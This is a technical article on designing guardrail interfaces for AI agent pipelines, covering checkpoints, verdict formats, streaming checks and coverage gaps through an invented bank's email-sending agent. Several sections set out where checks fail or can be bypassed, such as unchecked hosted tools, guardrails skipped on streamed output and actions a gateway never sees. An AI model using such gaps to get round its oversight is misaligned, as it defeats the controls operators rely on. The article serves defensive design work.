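# Designing guardrail interfaces for AI pipelines: verdicts, modifications, reasons and chains of checks

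## What a guardrail interface does

A guardrail is a check that inspects content or a proposed action inside an AI system and can block or change it. A guardrail interface specifies what each check receives, what it may return, and what the program running it does next, including when the check returns no usable result. With a shared interface, a developer can write a guardrail once and use it in several systems, or replace one guardrail with another without changing the rest of the system.

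### Where guardrails sit in an AI pipeline

A language model takes in text and returns text. Ordinary software around the model does everything else in a product, and the path a request takes through that software is the pipeline. The software adds instructions and the earlier conversation to the user's message and sends it all to the model (the model call). Often it also sends a list of tools, which are functions the software can run, such as a database query or a bank transfer. The model may then return a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and supplies its arguments. The software runs the tool and calls the model again with the result, repeating this loop until the model returns an answer for the user. A system that works in this loop is an agent.

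The running example is an invented bank. In the support chat, a customer asks the bank's agent to email her accountant a summary of last month's card fees. The model first proposes a tool call to look up the fees, and the software runs it. The model then proposes a second tool call, `send_email`, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The software sends the email, and the model returns a short confirmation for the customer.

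A check could sit at several points along this path: on the customer's message before the model receives it, on each tool call before it runs, on each tool result before it goes back to the model, and on the final answer. A checkpoint is a point where the software calls guardrails, and the payload is the content or action it passes to them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting agents, treats the check on the final answer as the last point of enforcement, which can block a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent. That check comes too late for the bank, because the email has already gone out. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, separates checks before, during and after execution, and argues that agents with tools need checks on tool arguments and downstream effects as well as on text.

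The host is the program that calls the guardrails and carries out their answers. It may be the application itself, a toolkit for building agents, or a gateway, which is a server that sits between many applications and the models they use. "Host" has a narrower meaning in the Model Context Protocol, which comes up below. Snowflake's *How MCP Connects AI Agents* uses the word only for the AI application that receives the user's request. A plug-in is a guardrail that someone writes separately and attaches to the host through the interface.

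### One checked call from start to finish

Suppose the bank has a single guardrail, a redactor that masks account numbers, and the model has just proposed the email. The host holds the tool call back and extracts the payload. The model's raw response also contains identifiers and usage counts that the redactor has no use for, so the host picks out the name of the tool and its arguments and adds a little context. In a minimal format, the request to the guardrail might look like this:

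```json
{
  "checkpoint": "before_tool",
  "payload": {
    "tool": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "office@accountant.example",
      "subject": "Card fees, September",
      "body": "Fees on account 40718826 came to 31.50."
    }
  },
  "context": { "user": "c-2291", "trace": "t-58" }
}
```

The host then calls the guardrail, either as a function in its own process or over the network, and waits. What comes back is the verdict, the guardrail's structured answer:

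```json
{
  "verdict": "modify",
  "payload": {
    "tool": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "office@accountant.example",
      "subject": "Card fees, September",
      "body": "Fees on account ****8826 came to 31.50."
    }
  },
  "reason_code": "account_number_masked"
}
```

The host reads the verdict and carries it out. Here it swaps the old arguments for the new ones and runs `send_email`. If the verdict had been "allow", the host would have run the call as the model proposed it, and if it had been "block", the host would have dropped the call and told the agent. If the redactor crashes, answers too late or returns something malformed, the host has no verdict and needs a rule for whether to send the email (failing open) or stop it (failing closed).

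Real hosts follow much the same sequence. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source gateway, and LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* describes four steps: the gateway extracts text and images from a request, sends them with metadata to the guardrail's web address, receives one of three answers, and enforces the decision along with any changes. The metadata is richer than in the bank's toy format and includes the user and team behind the request, whether the payload is going to the model or coming back from it, and identifiers for the call and the conversation. Agent toolkits usually use a hook, which Pillar Security describes as a callback that the host runs before an action executes, with enough context for a separate program to judge the action. A code sample from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, registers a hook on tool calls, sends the tool's name, parameters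 and session to an evaluator, and raises an error if the evaluator denies the call.

In all of these designs, the guardrail returns a judgement on the email, and only the host can act on it. Microsoft's toolkit works the same way, with the host layer calling the policy component and enforcing what it returns. So even a faultless guardrail protects nothing if the host mishandles its verdicts or if traffic bypasses the host. NeuralTrust, a guardrail vendor, warns users of its LiteLLM integration that the check does not cover requests an application sends straight to a model provider, or shell commands an agent runs on a developer's own machine.

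Last, the host writes a log entry. In Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, the vocabulary for these entries includes the outcome (allow, deny, escalate or warn), a severity level, and a trace identifier that links the decision to other events in the same request. The host also has to log checks that did not run. If an operator configures LiteLLM to fail open, the gateway writes a "critical" log line with the call and trace identifiers each time a request skips a broken guardrail, so the operator can count the skips.

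### Why hosts and guardrails need a common interface

A private format would be enough for all of this if there were only one host and one guardrail, but different hosts expect different formats. To signal the same refusal, a guardrail answers `BLOCKED` to LiteLLM and "deny" under Microsoft's specification. Under a draft for the Model Context Protocol, as WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026) illustrates it, the guardrail returns a field `valid` set to false and a severity of "error". The requests differ too, so every pair of host and guardrail that is to work together needs an adapter, a piece of code that translates between the two.

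Without a shared interface, M hosts and N guardrails need M × N adapters, so five hosts and eight guardrails need 40. With a shared interface, each host and each guardrail implements it once, which takes M + N implementations, or 13 in this example. Adding a ninth guardrail then takes one more implementation instead of five more adapters.

The saving is M × N − (M + N), which equals (M − 1)(N − 1) − 1. For the five hosts and eight guardrails, it is 27. For two hosts and two guardrails it is zero, and for a single host it is minus one. For example, a company with one gateway and eight guardrails would write eight adapters, or nine implementations of a shared interface. The count also assumes that somebody wants every pairing and that an adapter and an implementation take about the same work. The argument applies more to an ecosystem, or to a large organisation with many teams, than to one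 application.

Even a single host can have a good reason to publish an interface. LiteLLM's generic API lets vendors add guardrails without changing LiteLLM's own source code. Before it existed, a vendor had to propose a change to that code, wait for the maintainers to review and merge it, keep vendor-specific code in LiteLLM's codebase, and update that code whenever the vendor's product changed. In LiteLLM's tutorial for this older route, the vendor creates a directory in the gateway's source tree, with one file for the guardrail's main class and another to initialise it. With the generic API, the vendor runs a web service that answers one kind of request, and can release new versions at any time. Fiddler, an outside vendor, has connected its detectors for secrets and personal data this way. Developers can also register guardrails for their own teams with an administrator's approval, but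 LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* limits this to guardrails that use the generic API.

Such an interface solves only one host's side of the problem. If each of the five hosts published its own generic API, each of the eight vendors would still have to support all five, so there would still be 40 adapters, written by the vendors instead of the hosts. NeuralTrust faces a small version of this problem. It supplies a custom file for LiteLLM and points customers to other integrations for Cursor and Claude Code, two AI programming tools, when they want checks on what an agent does locally. Some hosts cannot use a particular guardrail at all. Diagrid's *MCP guardrails* run only when the developer calls tools through Diagrid's own workflow software, and the company warns that LangGraph, a popular agent framework, and the standard Python client for the Model Context Protocol cannot use them.

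Several groups are therefore working on interfaces that belong to no single host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Duraphe explains in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that before MCP, every AI vendor built its own incompatible way of connecting an agent to a company's systems. Degiorgio and Chan (2026), two Bloomberg staff who presented a proposal for checks in MCP, argue that a similar problem now exists with the controls companies need between the model and the data. MCP has no standard way to apply these controls, so each company builds its own proxies.

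In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol community chartered a working group on interceptors. Its *Interceptors Charter* describes many sidecars (helper programs that run beside an application), proxies and gateways that are largely impossible to reuse, "creating an M × N integration problem". The group proposes two types of interceptor. A validator inspects a payload and only passes or fails it, while a mutator returns a changed payload. In the slides for their talk, Degiorgio and Chan run the same sentence, which contains a social security number, through one of each. The validator blocks it, and the mutator passes it on with the number redacted. The charter leaves the internals of each host out of scope, so the standard would govern the messages between host and guardrail. Developers of each of the M hosts would still have to write the code that holds a call back and acts on the guardrail's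 answer.

A hook alone does not give these groups what they want. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two common toolkits, let developers attach code at set points but have no built-in safety semantics. A developer can run a check there, but the toolkit does not define what "deny" or "modify" means. Microsoft says its Agent Control Specification adds more than interception points. It standardises the input, gathers evidence from classifiers and other services, converts results into a fixed set of decisions, has the host enforce them, and prescribes what happens when any of this fails.

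Microsoft (2026) announced that specification on 2 June. OWASP has a separate project with the same initials, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, which also aims at controls that developers can carry from one agent framework to another. Together with the MCP effort, that makes three candidate standards. If all five hosts and all eight guardrails had to support all three, they would need 39 implementations, one fewer than with no standard. That is the worst case, since a host and a guardrail need only one interface in common.

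The Model Context Protocol (MCP) candidate, an interceptor proposal, is still a draft. In late November 2026, the protocol's index of accepted and final proposals contained no interceptor proposal. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005*, a design record from a project that intends to comply, lists the original proposal as closed and a successor as open. In August, Gaikwad (2026) observed in *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols*, an individual submission to the internet's standards process, that no specification yet defined how intermediaries between agents and tools must behave. A designer who starts now will have to choose an interface before the field has settled on one.

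### Four guardrails for one email

The bank needs more than a redactor. Before `send_email` runs, four guardrails check the call:

| Guardrail | What it checks | Where it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds account numbers and masks them | Locally | 5 ms |
| B | Classifies the content as harmful or harmless | Remote service | 120 ms |
| C | Compares the recipient with an allow-list | Locally | 10 ms |
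| D | Judges, with a language model, whether the call fits the user's request | Language model | 600 ms |

A is a mutator, while the other three leave the payload unchanged. A, B and D have close counterparts among the products that *guardscope* (2026) surveys. Presidio detects and redacts sensitive content in tool payloads, as A does. Llama Guard is a model that classifies inputs and outputs, like B. LlamaFirewall includes an alignment check, which resembles D because it compares an agent's behaviour with its stated goal. C is a plain rule, like the one in LiteLLM's sample code that blocks a tool call if its file path contains two consecutive dots, a common trick for escaping from a permitted folder.

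The bank cannot drop C and D and rely on the classifier. *AgentTrust* objects that Llama Guard's verdict on `rm -rf /`, a command that deletes every file on a machine, will depend on the surrounding text, when it should depend on the fact that the deletion can't be undone. Guardrail B has the same weakness. It would pass the email, a courteous summary of card fees, because the text contains nothing harmful, even if an attacker had put his own address in the recipient field. C would catch that, but it would pass an email to the accountant that the customer never asked for. Only D compares the call with her request.

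The bank and the timings are invented. For comparison, *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) cites a median of 53 ms for the Open Agent Passport, a specification for authorising tool calls against fixed policies. D takes more than ten times as long, and the customer has to wait for it.

The designer of the bank's host must now decide which checkpoints should call which guardrails, and whether the pipeline should wait for them. The designer must also decide which verdicts a guardrail may return and how the host writes a changed payload back without damaging it. The customer, the agent and the bank's operators need different accounts of why a call failed. The host needs a rule for handling a guardrail that breaks and another for combining four verdicts into one decision. It also needs a written contract that the author of a fifth guardrail can build and test against.

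## Choosing where and when a check runs

One request from the bank's customer leads to three model calls and two tool calls. If the host can pause before and after each of these five calls, it can run checks at ten points. Running four guardrails at every point would take forty runs, most of them useless. For example, Guardrail C has no recipient to look up until the model proposes the email.

### What a check can still change at each point

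Besides the checkpoints around each model call and tool call, some hosts run checks alongside the model.

| Checkpoint | What the guardrail receives | What the host can still change | What it can no longer change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | Messages, earlier tool results, tool definitions | Anything the model is about to read | Tool calls from earlier rounds |
| Alongside the model call | The same | Whether the response goes any further | What the model has received |
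| After the model call | An answer or a proposed tool call | The answer or the call | The cost of the model call |
| Before a tool runs | The tool's name and arguments | The arguments, or whether the tool runs | The cost of the model call |
| After a tool runs | The tool's result | What the model reads of the result | Whatever the tool did |

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification includes all of these points except the parallel one, and adds four more: the agent's startup, its shutdown, the arrival of the user's message, and the final answer. A network gateway does not reach all eight. The open-source gateway project agentgateway (2026) covers the four points around model and tool calls and needs other software for the rest.

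It can be useful to check the same `send_email` call both after the model produces it and before the tool runs, because the two checkpoints can sit in different programs. A gateway between the application and the model receives the proposed call, but the application runs it and might change the arguments first. A gateway can also miss tool results. NeuralTrust's LiteLLM connector, for example, inspects a result only when the application includes it in the next request to the model.

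*Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes the same gap in AWS's own product. The standard guardrails check prompts and model responses, but not the tool parameters and outside data that pass between the agent and its tools. AWS fills the gap with hooks before the agent starts on a request, before each tool call and after it. It suggests running the fullest set of checks on incoming messages, applying lighter, tool-specific rules before a call, and searching results from outside for unwanted content.

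Running a check too early can make a request fail. If the customer types her account number into the chat and A masks it before the model call, the model can't pass the number to the fee lookup. So A should run just before `send_email`, when the number is about to leave the bank. C and D should run there too, because both check the proposed email. B can usefully run twice, on the customer's message and on the email.

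### Running a check alongside the model

In LiteLLM, the operator chooses when a guardrail runs with the `mode` setting. According to LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail*, a `pre_call` guardrail runs before the model call and can block or mask the request, and a `post_call` guardrail can do the same to an unstreamed response. LiteLLM sends the request to a `during_call` guardrail and the model at the same time.

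Suppose B takes its usual 120 ms and the model takes two seconds. The customer waits 2.12 seconds with `pre_call` but only two seconds with `during_call`, because B runs at the same time as the model. B can still block the response with `during_call` because, according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*, the gateway does not return the response until the check completes. If B were slower than the model, the customer would wait for B instead.

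A mutator doesn't work reliably in this mode. A needs only 5 ms to return a masked request, but the host may already have sent the original by then, and LiteLLM warns that edits may arrive too late. The host could cancel the model call and start again with the masked text, but that would lose the time this mode is meant to save, and the model provider would already have received the account number. Some validators are unsuitable for the same reason. If the bank wants to keep messages containing secrets from the model provider, a `during_call` block comes too late, even though it stops the customer from receiving an answer.

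OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends a blocking guardrail, which finishes before the agent starts, when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and a parallel one when low latency matters more than avoiding work that may be thrown away. Suppose B checks 10,000 requests a day and blocks 1% of them. Running B as a blocking check adds 120 ms to every request, or 20 minutes of waiting a day across all customers, while running it in parallel wastes up to 100 model calls a day. Many designers would accept those wasted calls for a chatbot without tools.

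Running a check in parallel is much riskier when the agent has tools. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for its JavaScript agent toolkit, says that input guardrails run in parallel with model and tool calls by default. The agent may already have run a tool by the time a guardrail triggers, which can do more than waste work, since an email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. An agent whose tools change anything outside the conversation needs blocking checks, or at least a second check right before the tool runs.

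LiteLLM also has a `logging_only` mode, which scans the request and response on a background worker after the call has finished, so it adds no waiting time but can't block either one.

### What the host should hand over

The toy request in the bank's first example would be too thin for guardrail D, because it leaves out the customer's own message. LiteLLM's generic API has a fuller set of fields, which would look like this for the bank:

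| Field | Example from the bank | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | The wording of a message, as plain strings | Finding account numbers, classifying content |
| Images | A photo of a bank card | Finding what a text check would miss |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of the fee lookup and `send_email` | Keeping a tool from users who may not have it |
| Tool calls | `send_email` with its arguments | Checking the recipient |
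| Messages with roles | The bank's instructions, the customer's request and the lookup result, each labelled | Telling the customer's words from everyone else's |
| Caller identity | Customer, team, organisation | Applying rules per user or team |
| Direction | To the model or back from it | Applying different rules to questions and answers |

LiteLLM sends tool definitions and messages with roles to the guardrail only on the way to the model. A `post_call` guardrail therefore receives the proposed `send_email` call without the conversation that led to it. To run D there, its author would have to store the request's messages and look them up by the call identifier when the response arrives.

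Microsoft's specification avoids this by making every call to the policy component self-contained. The host sends a `policy_target`, which is the thing to judge, and a `snapshot` of the surrounding context, such as earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read. In Microsoft's example, an access token for Slack, the workplace chat service, may be fine for posting a meeting summary but become dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. No guardrail could distinguish these cases from the text of the post alone. Keeping the target separate from the context also seems wise, since a guardrail that receives both as a single text may block a harmless email because of something in an old message.

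Many guardrails still receive only bare text, as in AWS's sample code. Before a tool runs, the code sends each text argument to the guardrail separately, labeled only as input or output. For the bank's email, one request would contain `office@accountant.example` but nothing to show that this is a recipient or that the tool sends email, so C could not run on it. The code also skips any argument that isn't a plain string, so if a tool took a list of recipients, the guardrail would check none of them.

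Missing roles also cause false alarms. A system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model, consists largely of commands, as does an attempt to hijack a model. LiteLLM reports that some desktop applications send a long system prompt with every request, and that a strict filter for prompt attacks can block it even when the user's text is harmless. LiteLLM's host code has the roles, so an operator can exclude the system prompt from the scan. On the route for Anthropic's message format, however, LiteLLM still scans a message labelled "system" inside the conversation, because the client wrote it. A host should trust a role label only as far as it trusts the sender, because the label is only the sender's claim.

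LiteLLM offers the same exclusion for tool results. This is riskier, because a web page or document can carry a stranger's instructions into the model's context. By default, the input guardrails in Portkey, another gateway, evaluate only the text of the last message. Images go unchecked, as does any earlier message that wasn't the last one in a previous request.

A guardrail interface should have separate fields for a claimed user and a verified user. Otherwise the author of a rule such as "only the payments team may send money" can't tell which one the rule relies on. NeuralTrust warns that anyone with a LiteLLM key can put any user's name in a request, so these names are good enough for attributing traffic but not for deciding permissions. For users of Open WebUI, a chat front end, NeuralTrust's guardrail can check a signed token and ignore any name without a valid signature.

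The host should still limit what it sends to each check. B is a remote service, so another company may read whatever the bank sends it. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises giving a reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. LiteLLM similarly limits what it shares from request headers, forwarding the values of approved headers and replacing the others with a note that they were present. The bank could send B the wording of the email without the customer's identity, and send the full conversation only to D.

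### Checking an answer while it streams

Chat products usually stream their answers, showing the text in small chunks as the model produces it. A check on a streamed answer has to handle incomplete text, and text cannot be taken back once it reaches the customer's screen.

The simplest approach is to check the answer after delivery. By default, a developer's own `post_call` guardrail in LiteLLM runs on the assembled response after the client has received every chunk of a stream, so it can only write a log entry. Portkey likewise describes its output guardrails on streams as informational only, and TrueFoundry, a third gateway vendor, skips output guardrails on streamed responses altogether. Anyone who tests a guardrail with streaming off and then turns streaming on may lose the protection without noticing. LiteLLM also lets an operator limit a guardrail to unstreamed requests, but a client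 can then avoid it by requesting a stream.

The host can also buffer the whole answer and release it only after checking it. LiteLLM does this by default for built-in guardrails such as Amazon's, but not for custom ones. Buffering is safe but slow. If a model writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds, and the customer sees nothing during that time.

Between these two, the host can check the text in pieces and hold back the last few characters until it knows that they are harmless. Suppose A also masks nine-digit tax numbers, and the model's answer arrives in two chunks:

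```
chunk 1:  Your tax number is 4129
chunk 2:  05537. Keep it safe.
```

If A checks each chunk by itself, it finds four digits and then five, neither of which is a tax number, so the customer sees all nine. To prevent this, the host must withhold any text that could still be the start of a match. The longest unfinished piece of a nine-digit number is eight digits, so the holdback is eight characters.

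After the first chunk, the host has 23 characters. It releases the first 15, "Your tax number", and keeps the last eight, " is 4129". When the second chunk arrives, A runs on the joined text, finds `412905537` and masks it before any digit is released. The host again keeps the last eight characters and releases them when the stream ends.

A holdback of four would have been enough for this split, but the host can't choose where chunks break. If the first chunk had ended after eight digits, a holdback of seven would have released the first digit, 4.

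For a pattern of at most L characters, the holdback is L − 1, plus any characters that the guardrail must read beyond the match. If A has to distinguish a nine-digit number from the start of a ten-digit one, it needs one more character and the holdback rises to nine. If the model may write the number with two hyphens, L is 11 and the holdback is at least ten. In LiteLLM, a guardrail can set the holdback for each text with `stream_holdback_chars`. At 50 tokens a second and roughly four characters per token, holding back eight characters adds only about 40 ms of delay.

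Netresearch's *ADR-088* (2026), a design record in the documentation of the TYPO3 content management system, describes how to redact secrets without a fixed length, such as access keys that begin with `sk-`. The software keeps the raw text, redacts all of it again whenever a chunk arrives, and releases all but the last 128 bytes. Once enough of a key has arrived to match the pattern, a marker replaces it, and any later characters of the key become part of the same match. The holdback therefore only has to cover the shortest recognisable key. The software has to start from the raw text each time because, if it kept `sk-***` and appended the next chunk, the rest of the key would no longer fit the pattern and would leak. An earlier version also stopped redacting after the first 50 KB, but Netresearch removed that rule because it exposed any secret further on.

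No such calculation exists for a classifier like B, because harmful content has no maximum length. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a guide to its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, recommends pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. Pieces of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but a check may miss a violation that spans two of them, so the toolkit also keeps a window of recent tokens, 50 by default. An option called `stream_first` sends tokens to the user while the buffer is still filling, and NVIDIA warns that objectionable text may already have been sent when the error arrives. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a similar choice. The default mode scans chunks before releasing them, while the asynchronous mode releases them immediately and blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. The asynchronous mode doesn't support masking because the text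 has already been sent, as in LiteLLM's `during_call` mode.

The classifier may also be unsuited to checking partial answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) observes that existing tools often take a detector trained on complete answers and apply it to a partial answer as if it were complete. Results from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, suggest that this can cause many false alarms. On full answers from their own test set, StreamSafe, the detectors Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 91.8 and 95.4 out of 100. Run sentence by sentence, the same detectors flagged 59% and 45% of the safe answers at least once. On BeaverTails, an older public test set, the figures were only 10% and 24%, though even 10% would mean interrupting many customers.

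Yu and colleagues trained a detector on partial answers and run it at the end of each sentence. It checks the text so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the user receives only sentences that have passed. An answer of 300 tokens in 15 sentences needs 15 checks, compared with 300 for a detector that runs on every token and one for a detector that runs only at the end. The researchers report that their detector catches 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flags 7.41% of safe ones. It did better than most of the alternatives they tested, but a bank would probably still want a polite way to recover from false alarms.

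The bank could stream its chat answers with a short holdback for A and a sentence-level check for B. It should buffer tool calls completely. The host can't run `send_email` until it has all the arguments, so buffering them adds no delay. TrueFoundry goes further and advises turning streaming off for any step whose output feeds a tool.

### What never reaches the checkpoint

A guardrail attached to `send_email` checks only the emails sent through that tool. If the bank's agent also had a tool for running commands on a server, it could send a message that way, and C would never receive the recipient.

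OpenAI's agent toolkit has several documented gaps of this kind. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. If the support agent passed the customer on to a payments agent, the payments agent's input guardrails would not run. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put checks next to the tool that has the side effect. But its tool guardrails work only on function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't run on hosted tools or on the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying changes to files. Those built-in tools are among the most powerful an agent can have. Arcjet, which sells a competing product, says the tool guardrails also miss handoffs between agents, and concedes that its own control misses both hosted tools and handoffs.

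*guardscope*, whose survey of products came up earlier, is mainly an attempt to measure such gaps. The researchers listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight placements for a control, ranging from no control at all to the kernel, the core of the operating system. They then worked out which placements check which paths:

| Where the control sits | Paths it always checks, of 15 | What it can inspect |
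|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over the web | 1 | The full request, with arguments |
| Gateway that local tool servers also go through | 3 | The same |
| The agent program's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session |
| Operating-system kernel | 13 | Files and network addresses, but no tool or session |

Checks placed where they cover the most paths have the least information to work with. A control in the kernel could detect that a process had opened a connection to a mail server, but it could not run D's comparison with the customer's request.

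Most of the table comes from analysis, but the researchers tested part of it by replaying a fixed script of 15 actions in each placement. They used no language model, so every run contained the same actions. The script covered only four of the 15 paths. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. They classed each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something outside the control, such as a network block. Before each run, they issued an action that the control had to refuse, because a control that hasn't finished starting up looks just like one with a gap. Designers could copy that step in their own tests.

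The runs agreed with the analysis for the actions they included. With permission checks inside the agent program and a gateway in front of it, the controls checked all seven tool calls in the script, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. Adding the gateway gave the controls more detail to inspect but did not extend them to any more paths. According to the analysis, checks placed outside the kernel miss five of the 15 paths, so combining gateways with in-program checks would not cover those five.

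ActPlane, a control in the kernel, had almost the reverse result. It checked seven of those eight other actions and none of the seven tool calls. Its position would allow much wider coverage, but a kernel control covers only the operations its developers have connected it to. Between them, the two set-ups checked 14 of the 15 actions, although the researchers did not run them together. "Checked" here means only that the action reached a control, which may still have made a bad decision.

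Some gaps can be closed without a guardrail. In two of the gateway placements, the researchers blocked direct network access by default, which stopped both direct connections in the script without any verdict. The bank could similarly give its support agent no command-line tool and let the server connect only to the model, the guardrail services, the fee database and the mail service.

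## Defining the verdicts a check can return

A guardrail that runs at the right checkpoint still fails if the host misreads its answer. The bank's redactor must be able to return a changed email, the recipient check must be able to stop one, and the host must be able to tell both answers from a crash. Current products use six main designs, with these signatures in simplified form:

```text
Exception       check(inputs)  -> inputs, or raise an exception to block
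Action field    check(request) -> {action, blocked_reason?, texts?,
                                   images?, structured_messages?}
Constructors    check(inputs)  -> allow() | block(reason)
                                | flag(reason, metadata)
                                | modify(texts, images, tool_calls)
Tripwire        check(input)   -> {tripwireTriggered: true | false, outputInfo}
Tool behaviour  check(call)    -> allow | rejectContent(message) | throwException
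Two types       validator(payload) -> decision
                mutator(payload)   -> payload
```

LiteLLM guardrails return a verdict through an exception, an action field or a constructor, depending on the kind of guardrail. OpenAI's agent toolkit uses tripwires for messages and a separate set of behaviours for tools. The split into two types comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal.

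### Exceptions used as blocks

To write a LiteLLM guardrail as a Python class, a developer implements one method, `apply_guardrail`. LiteLLM lets the call proceed if the method returns its inputs, edited or not, and blocks it if the method raises an exception. This interface takes very little code to implement, and a bug that raises an error also blocks the call.

Crashes raise exceptions too. The sample class from LiteLLM sends each text to a remote service and raises a plain `Exception` if the service returns "BLOCK", but `raise_for_status()` also raises an exception if the service returns an HTTP error. The documented response to a blocked request contains the message "Content blocked: Policy violation", an error type of "None" and the code "500", the web's standard code for an internal server error. An application would have to read the error message to find out that the server was working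 and had refused the request. Many client programs also resend a request after a 500, so the same request might fail the check several times.

This design makes it hard to fail open. Suppose the bank's operator decides that an outage of classifier B shouldn't stop the chat. If the host catches every exception from B and carries on, it will also let through every message that B rejects.

A dedicated exception solves most of this. In *Custom Guardrail*, part of Cloudera's data platform documentation, a guardrail raises a `GuardrailBlockedError` to block a call, so a host can treat every other exception as a guardrail error. But a remote service can't raise an exception inside the host, so it has to send back some kind of record.

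### Records with an action field

LiteLLM's generic API for remote guardrails uses a record with an `action` field. `BLOCKED` stops the request, `NONE` lets it through unchanged, and `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` lets it through with changes. Because a block is an ordinary response, LiteLLM can handle it separately from failures. A valid `BLOCKED` stops the request even if the operator has set the gateway to ignore guardrail errors. The gateway can retry a check that timed out, but it never retries one that returned `BLOCKED`.

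The record's other fields are optional, however, and nothing ties them to the action. A small mistake in the redactor could produce this:

```json
{ "action": "NONE", "texts": ["Fees on account ****8826 came to 31.50."] }
```

`NONE` is documented to mean that the request proceeds unchanged, so the host would discard the masked text and send the full account number. The opposite mistake, returning `BLOCKED` with modified text, does less harm in LiteLLM because the gateway raises an error anyway. But the developers of another host might reasonably read the combination as "block the original and send this instead". A guardrail can also return `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` with no changed content.

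Three actions and four optional fields make 3 × 2⁴ = 48 possible response shapes. `NONE` makes sense only with no fields, and `BLOCKED` with only a reason. `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED` needs at least one of the three content fields and no blocking reason, which gives seven shapes. So nine of the 48 shapes are consistent, and the host's developers have to decide how to handle the other 39. The sample server in LiteLLM's documentation doesn't help authors avoid the inconsistent shapes, since it declares the action as a plain string and every other response field as optional.

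### Constructor functions

LiteLLM's *Custom Code Guardrail* describes a third option, for short Python-like scripts that run in a sandbox. Each script ends by calling one of four functions. `block` takes a reason but has no parameter for text, so a script can't return modified text with a block. A script can still contain several checks. One of LiteLLM's examples masks social security and card numbers, but returns `block` if a request contains SQL code.

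All the arguments of `modify` are optional, so a script can return it without supplying a change. The example that redacts email addresses returns `modify` for every request, including those without an address. If A worked this way, the bank's log would show a modification for every email, and an operator would have to compare the texts before and after the check to find out how often A had masked something.

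Another example calls an outside moderation service and returns `allow()` if the service fails, with a comment reminding the author to decide whether to allow or block. The host then receives an ordinary "allow" for unchecked content. No return type can prevent this, so the rules for plug-in authors should require them to raise an error when a check can't finish, which lets the host apply its own failure policy.

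### Tripwires and tool behaviours

In OpenAI's JavaScript toolkit, a guardrail on a message returns a true/false value, `tripwireTriggered`, along with any extra information. If the value is true, the toolkit throws an error and halts the run. A single true/false value is unlikely to be contradictory, but it is easy to get backwards. An example in the documentation, as it stood in March 2026, seems to have this bug. The guardrail is meant to stop people from asking a support agent for help with maths homework, but the code triggers the tripwire when the message is *not* homework. The sample then submits an equation and prints "this is unexpected" if the guardrail doesn't trip.

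A true/false value also can't represent a missing answer. In this example and the next one on the page, another model does the checking, and if it returned nothing, the expression would evaluate to false and the message would pass.

Tool guardrails in the same toolkit have three behaviours, including `rejectContent` and `throwException`. With `rejectContent`, the toolkit skips the tool call or replaces its result, gives the model a message, and continues the run. `throwException` ends the run. The distinction is useful because a mistyped address calls for a correction, while an attempted theft may call for ending the run.

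The toolkit has no behaviour for changing a payload. OpenAI's sample guardrail `redact_output` replaces the whole tool result with "Output contained sensitive data." If the bank used it on the fee lookup, the agent would lose the entire list of fees because of one account number. An author could get around this by putting a masked copy of the list into the rejection message, but then the log would record a rejection. This workaround isn't available before a tool runs, because a rejected call doesn't run. A could only tell the model to write the email again without the number.

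### Separate validators and mutators in MCP

The MCP interceptor proposal divides guardrails into validators, which return a decision, and mutators, which return a payload. In the version Degiorgio and Chan presented, both types declare which events they apply to and whether they run on requests or responses.

The original proposal, written by Sambhav Kothari of Bloomberg and dated 4 November 2025, had a third type, observability, for guardrails that only record what passes. In April 2026, *Updated SEP* (Degiorgio, 2026) removed this type and gave validators and mutators an audit mode instead. (SEP stands for "specification enhancement proposal".) Peder Holdgaard Pedersen of Saxo Bank, who leads the working group with Kothari, Degiorgio and a third Bloomberg employee, objected that the results of validators and mutators matter, while an observer is just a place to send data, so treating observation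 as a mode of the other two makes the design less intuitive.

Degiorgio gave two main reasons for the change. Early feedback had warned against competing with OpenTelemetry, an established standard for logs and traces. Also, a mutator in audit mode can compute a modification without applying it, which a pure observer cannot do. The charter Model Context Protocol published later that month has only the two types.

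Separating validators from mutators lets the host determine, before it calls a guardrail, whether the result can change the payload. This helps with permissions because an operator can let an outside vendor supply validators and keep mutators in-house. A guardrail also can't return a block together with modified text, because it returns either a decision or a mutated payload.

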